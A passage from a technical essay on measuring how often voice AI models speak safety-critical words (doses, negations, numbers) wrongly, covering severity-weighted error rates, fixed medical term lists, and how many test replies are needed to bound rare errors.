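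*VoxSafeBench* uses DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, to label open-ended replies and OpenAI's moderation service to score their toxicity. Its published protocol uses Whisper to check the recordings played to the models but describes no such check for the models' own speech, so the judge probably reads the text that each model returns. None of the metrics for its 22 tasks measures whether a model said its reply correctly.

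That is reasonable because *VoxSafeBench* was built to test whether models respond appropriately to what they hear, such as a child's voice or slurred speech. A good score shows that a model chose suitable words. But the labels can depend on a single clause. A reply to a child who asks how to use a power drill gets credit for awareness only if it mentions that the speaker is a child. Under another rule, a reply to a harmful request is unsafe if it contains any usable harmful content. Labelling a transcript of the speech by the same rules, and counting how many labels change, would directly measure how often a mismatch alters a safety judgement.

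### Counting critical errors

A severity-weighted score avoids WER's equal weighting by starting from the words that matter:

1. Before listening, mark the critical words in the response text: negations, numbers and their units, names, conditions, warnings and refusals.
2. Align the response text with the recogniser transcript, and have a person listen to the marked words.
3. Count a critical error wherever the speech omits or changes a marked word in a way that alters the meaning.
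4. Add a critical error for any instruction, number, name or abusive remark that is only in the speech.
5. Report the number of critical errors per reply and the share of replies with at least one, separately from WER.

The fourth step is necessary because checking marked words would miss speech that has no corresponding text. The second step needs a person because a speech recogniser can hide an error. Listening only to short stretches around the marked words would keep the work manageable.

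Suppose two models each give 1,000 replies of 50 words. The first makes 1,000 errors, a WER of 2%, and five of them are critical. The second makes 250 errors, a WER of 0.5%, but 50 of them are critical. The second model makes ten times as many critical errors even though its WER is a quarter of the first's.

Speech recognition researchers have tried several ways of doing this. *Exploring the Potential of Multimodal LLM with Knowledge-Intensive Multimodal ASR* (2024) proposes a severity-aware WER. People or a language model label each of the *K* mismatches as critical, minor or acceptable, with weights *w* of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. With *N* words in the reference text, the score is:

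severity-aware WER = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ) / *N*

The 20-word tablet answer with "ten" for "two", a missing "not" and an extra "some" had a WER of 15%. If the first two errors are critical and the third is acceptable, the severity-aware WER is 2.2/20, or 11%. This is lower than the WER, even though the speech contains two dangerous errors. Under these weights, five harmless slips also count as much as one wrong dose, so a model could improve its score by correcting only its filler words. Changing the weights would help, but enough trivial errors can still outweigh a serious one in any single total. Counting critical errors separately avoids this.

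*MedWER* (2026) computes an error rate only for terms on a fixed medical list. A program matches the longest terms first and treats a multi-word term as one unit. Earlier methods used a language-processing model or a commercial service to find the medical words during the test, so two laboratories could get different medical error rates from the same transcripts. A fixed list prevents this, and a comparison of voice models would need one too.

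Medical terms need a separate error rate because a low overall rate can hide errors in them. In PriMock57, a set of medical conversations, they make up 2.70% of the words. A system that got all of them wrong but made no other mistakes would have a WER of 2.7%. Qwen2.5-Omni's average mismatch rates of 1.2% to 2.4% don't by themselves rule out that most of the medical terms in such a conversation were wrong, although it's unlikely that all of a model's errors would fall on them.

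A list of medical terms would miss some of the most dangerous errors, such as those involving "not" or "two". *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) shows how easily such words can be overlooked. In its study of automatic Alzheimer's detection from recordings of people describing a picture, a high WER didn't significantly worsen detection. The most common recognition errors were mostly in stopwords, frequent words that text-processing programs often discard because they carry little meaning. But the study used the standard English stopword list from the NLTK software library, which includes "not". Losing that word may not affect dementia detection, but it can reverse the meaning of an instruction to a patient, so the choice of critical words has to depend on how people will use the speech.

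The largest set of expert ratings comes from *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* (2022). Speech-language pathologists rated 3,473 recognition errors in recordings of people with speech impairments, scoring each error 0, 1 or 2 according to how well the transcript preserved the speaker's meaning.

| Rating | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2: major error | 1,826 | 53% |
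| 1: some error, but the meaning survives | 786 | 23% |
| 0: the mildest rating | 861 | 25% |

About half of the errors therefore changed the meaning significantly, which is within the 31% to 66% range that Gu and colleagues found across seven recognisers. Neither figure measures voice models, though. Recognisers and speech generators make different mistakes, and impaired speech is unusually hard to transcribe. The pathologists also rated changes in meaning rather than danger. An error can change the meaning of a sentence about the weather without harming anyone, so the share of critical errors is presumably well below half.

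None of these four studies measured harm to a patient, and none involved a voice model speaking its own replies. Their methods could transfer to voice models, but the studies don't estimate how often a voice model makes a dangerous error.

### How many replies a test needs

Critical errors are rare enough that a small test will often find none. If each reply independently has a probability *p* of a critical error, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

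(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996. If a tester finds no failures in *n* replies, the true rate is therefore probably below 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three". To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 replies with no failures.

Existing benchmarks are too small for that. The table gives the best bound each could provide if a model made no critical errors.

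| Test | Items | Upper bound after zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| All of *VoiceAssistant-Eval* | 10,497 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Explicitly harmful requests in *VoxSafeBench* | 8,708 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Sensitive questions near bystanders in *VoxSafeBench* | 400 | 1 in 133 |

A single critical error increases the number of replies needed. With one error in *n* replies, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need roughly 47,000 replies to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. The tester should fix the number of replies in advance, because adding more until the result looks good enough would bias the test.

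The replies also have to be independent. One user's Japanese voice model made the same mistakes with numbers every time, so running a prompt 100 times may provide little more information than running it once. If the model always picks its most probable token, as in *TELEVAL*, repeating a prompt should add nothing. Thirty thousand replies to 300 prompts would provide much more information about those prompts than about new ones.

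The bound also covers only the mixture of replies in the test. If 1% of ordinary replies mention a dose, a random sample of 30,000 contains about 300 that do. Finding no wrong doses would then rule out only an error rate above 1% among replies that mention a dose. A developer who cares about doses should test 30,000 replies that mention one, in the voices and languages the product will use.

Errors that the checker misses also weaken the bound. If the checker detects a fraction *s* of critical errors and finds none in *n* replies, the bound is 3/(*ns*). A recogniser that missed 40% of critical errors would raise the number of replies needed from 30,000 to 50,000. Human listeners would miss fewer, and the listening time isn't prohibitive. At 150 words a minute, a 50-word reply takes 20 seconds, so 30,000 replies take about 167 hours.

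### Whether a low average error rate is enough

For a voice model with a WER of 1% or 2%, monitoring the text is probably adequate. Many of the counted errors come from the recogniser, and many of the real ones don't matter. Harmful content also tends to be long, so a few mispronounced words won't hide a page of abuse or weapon instructions from a text monitor, and a few random slips are very unlikely to turn harmless text into a page of abuse. For this kind of content, the main risk is that the model generates it in the text, where a monitor has a good chance of catching it.

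The argument fails for advice in which one word decides what the listener does. Suppose a reply contains three critical words, each with the same 1% chance of being wrong as any other word. About 3% of such replies would contain a critical error. Even if the recogniser caused nine out of ten measured errors, the model would still say a critical word wrong in 0.3% of replies, or about 1 in 330. To reduce that to 1 in 10,000, the model would have to say critical words about 30 times more reliably.

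Models might do so, because "two" and "not" are short words that are very common in training data. But names of medicines are rare, and long numbers caused several of the errors that users and testers noticed. LLaMA-Omni2's results on factual questions also show that a model can have a low average error rate and still spoil many answers. The error rate on critical words alone would settle the matter, but the benchmarks don't report it.

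Average WER is also a poor measure of speech that has no corresponding text. If a model adds a 50-word monologue to one reply in 10,000, and replies average 50 words, the pooled WER rises by only 0.01 percentage points. Such a monologue would probably not appear in a benchmark of a few thousand questions, but a service that gives a million replies a day would produce about 100 of them daily.

The same WER can be low enough for a voice model that tells stories but far too high for one that reads out prescriptions. The developer of a prescription reader could keep the text monitor for harmful content and add an audio check for replies that contain critical words. Showing the dose on a screen could also help the listener notice when the spoken dose is wrong.
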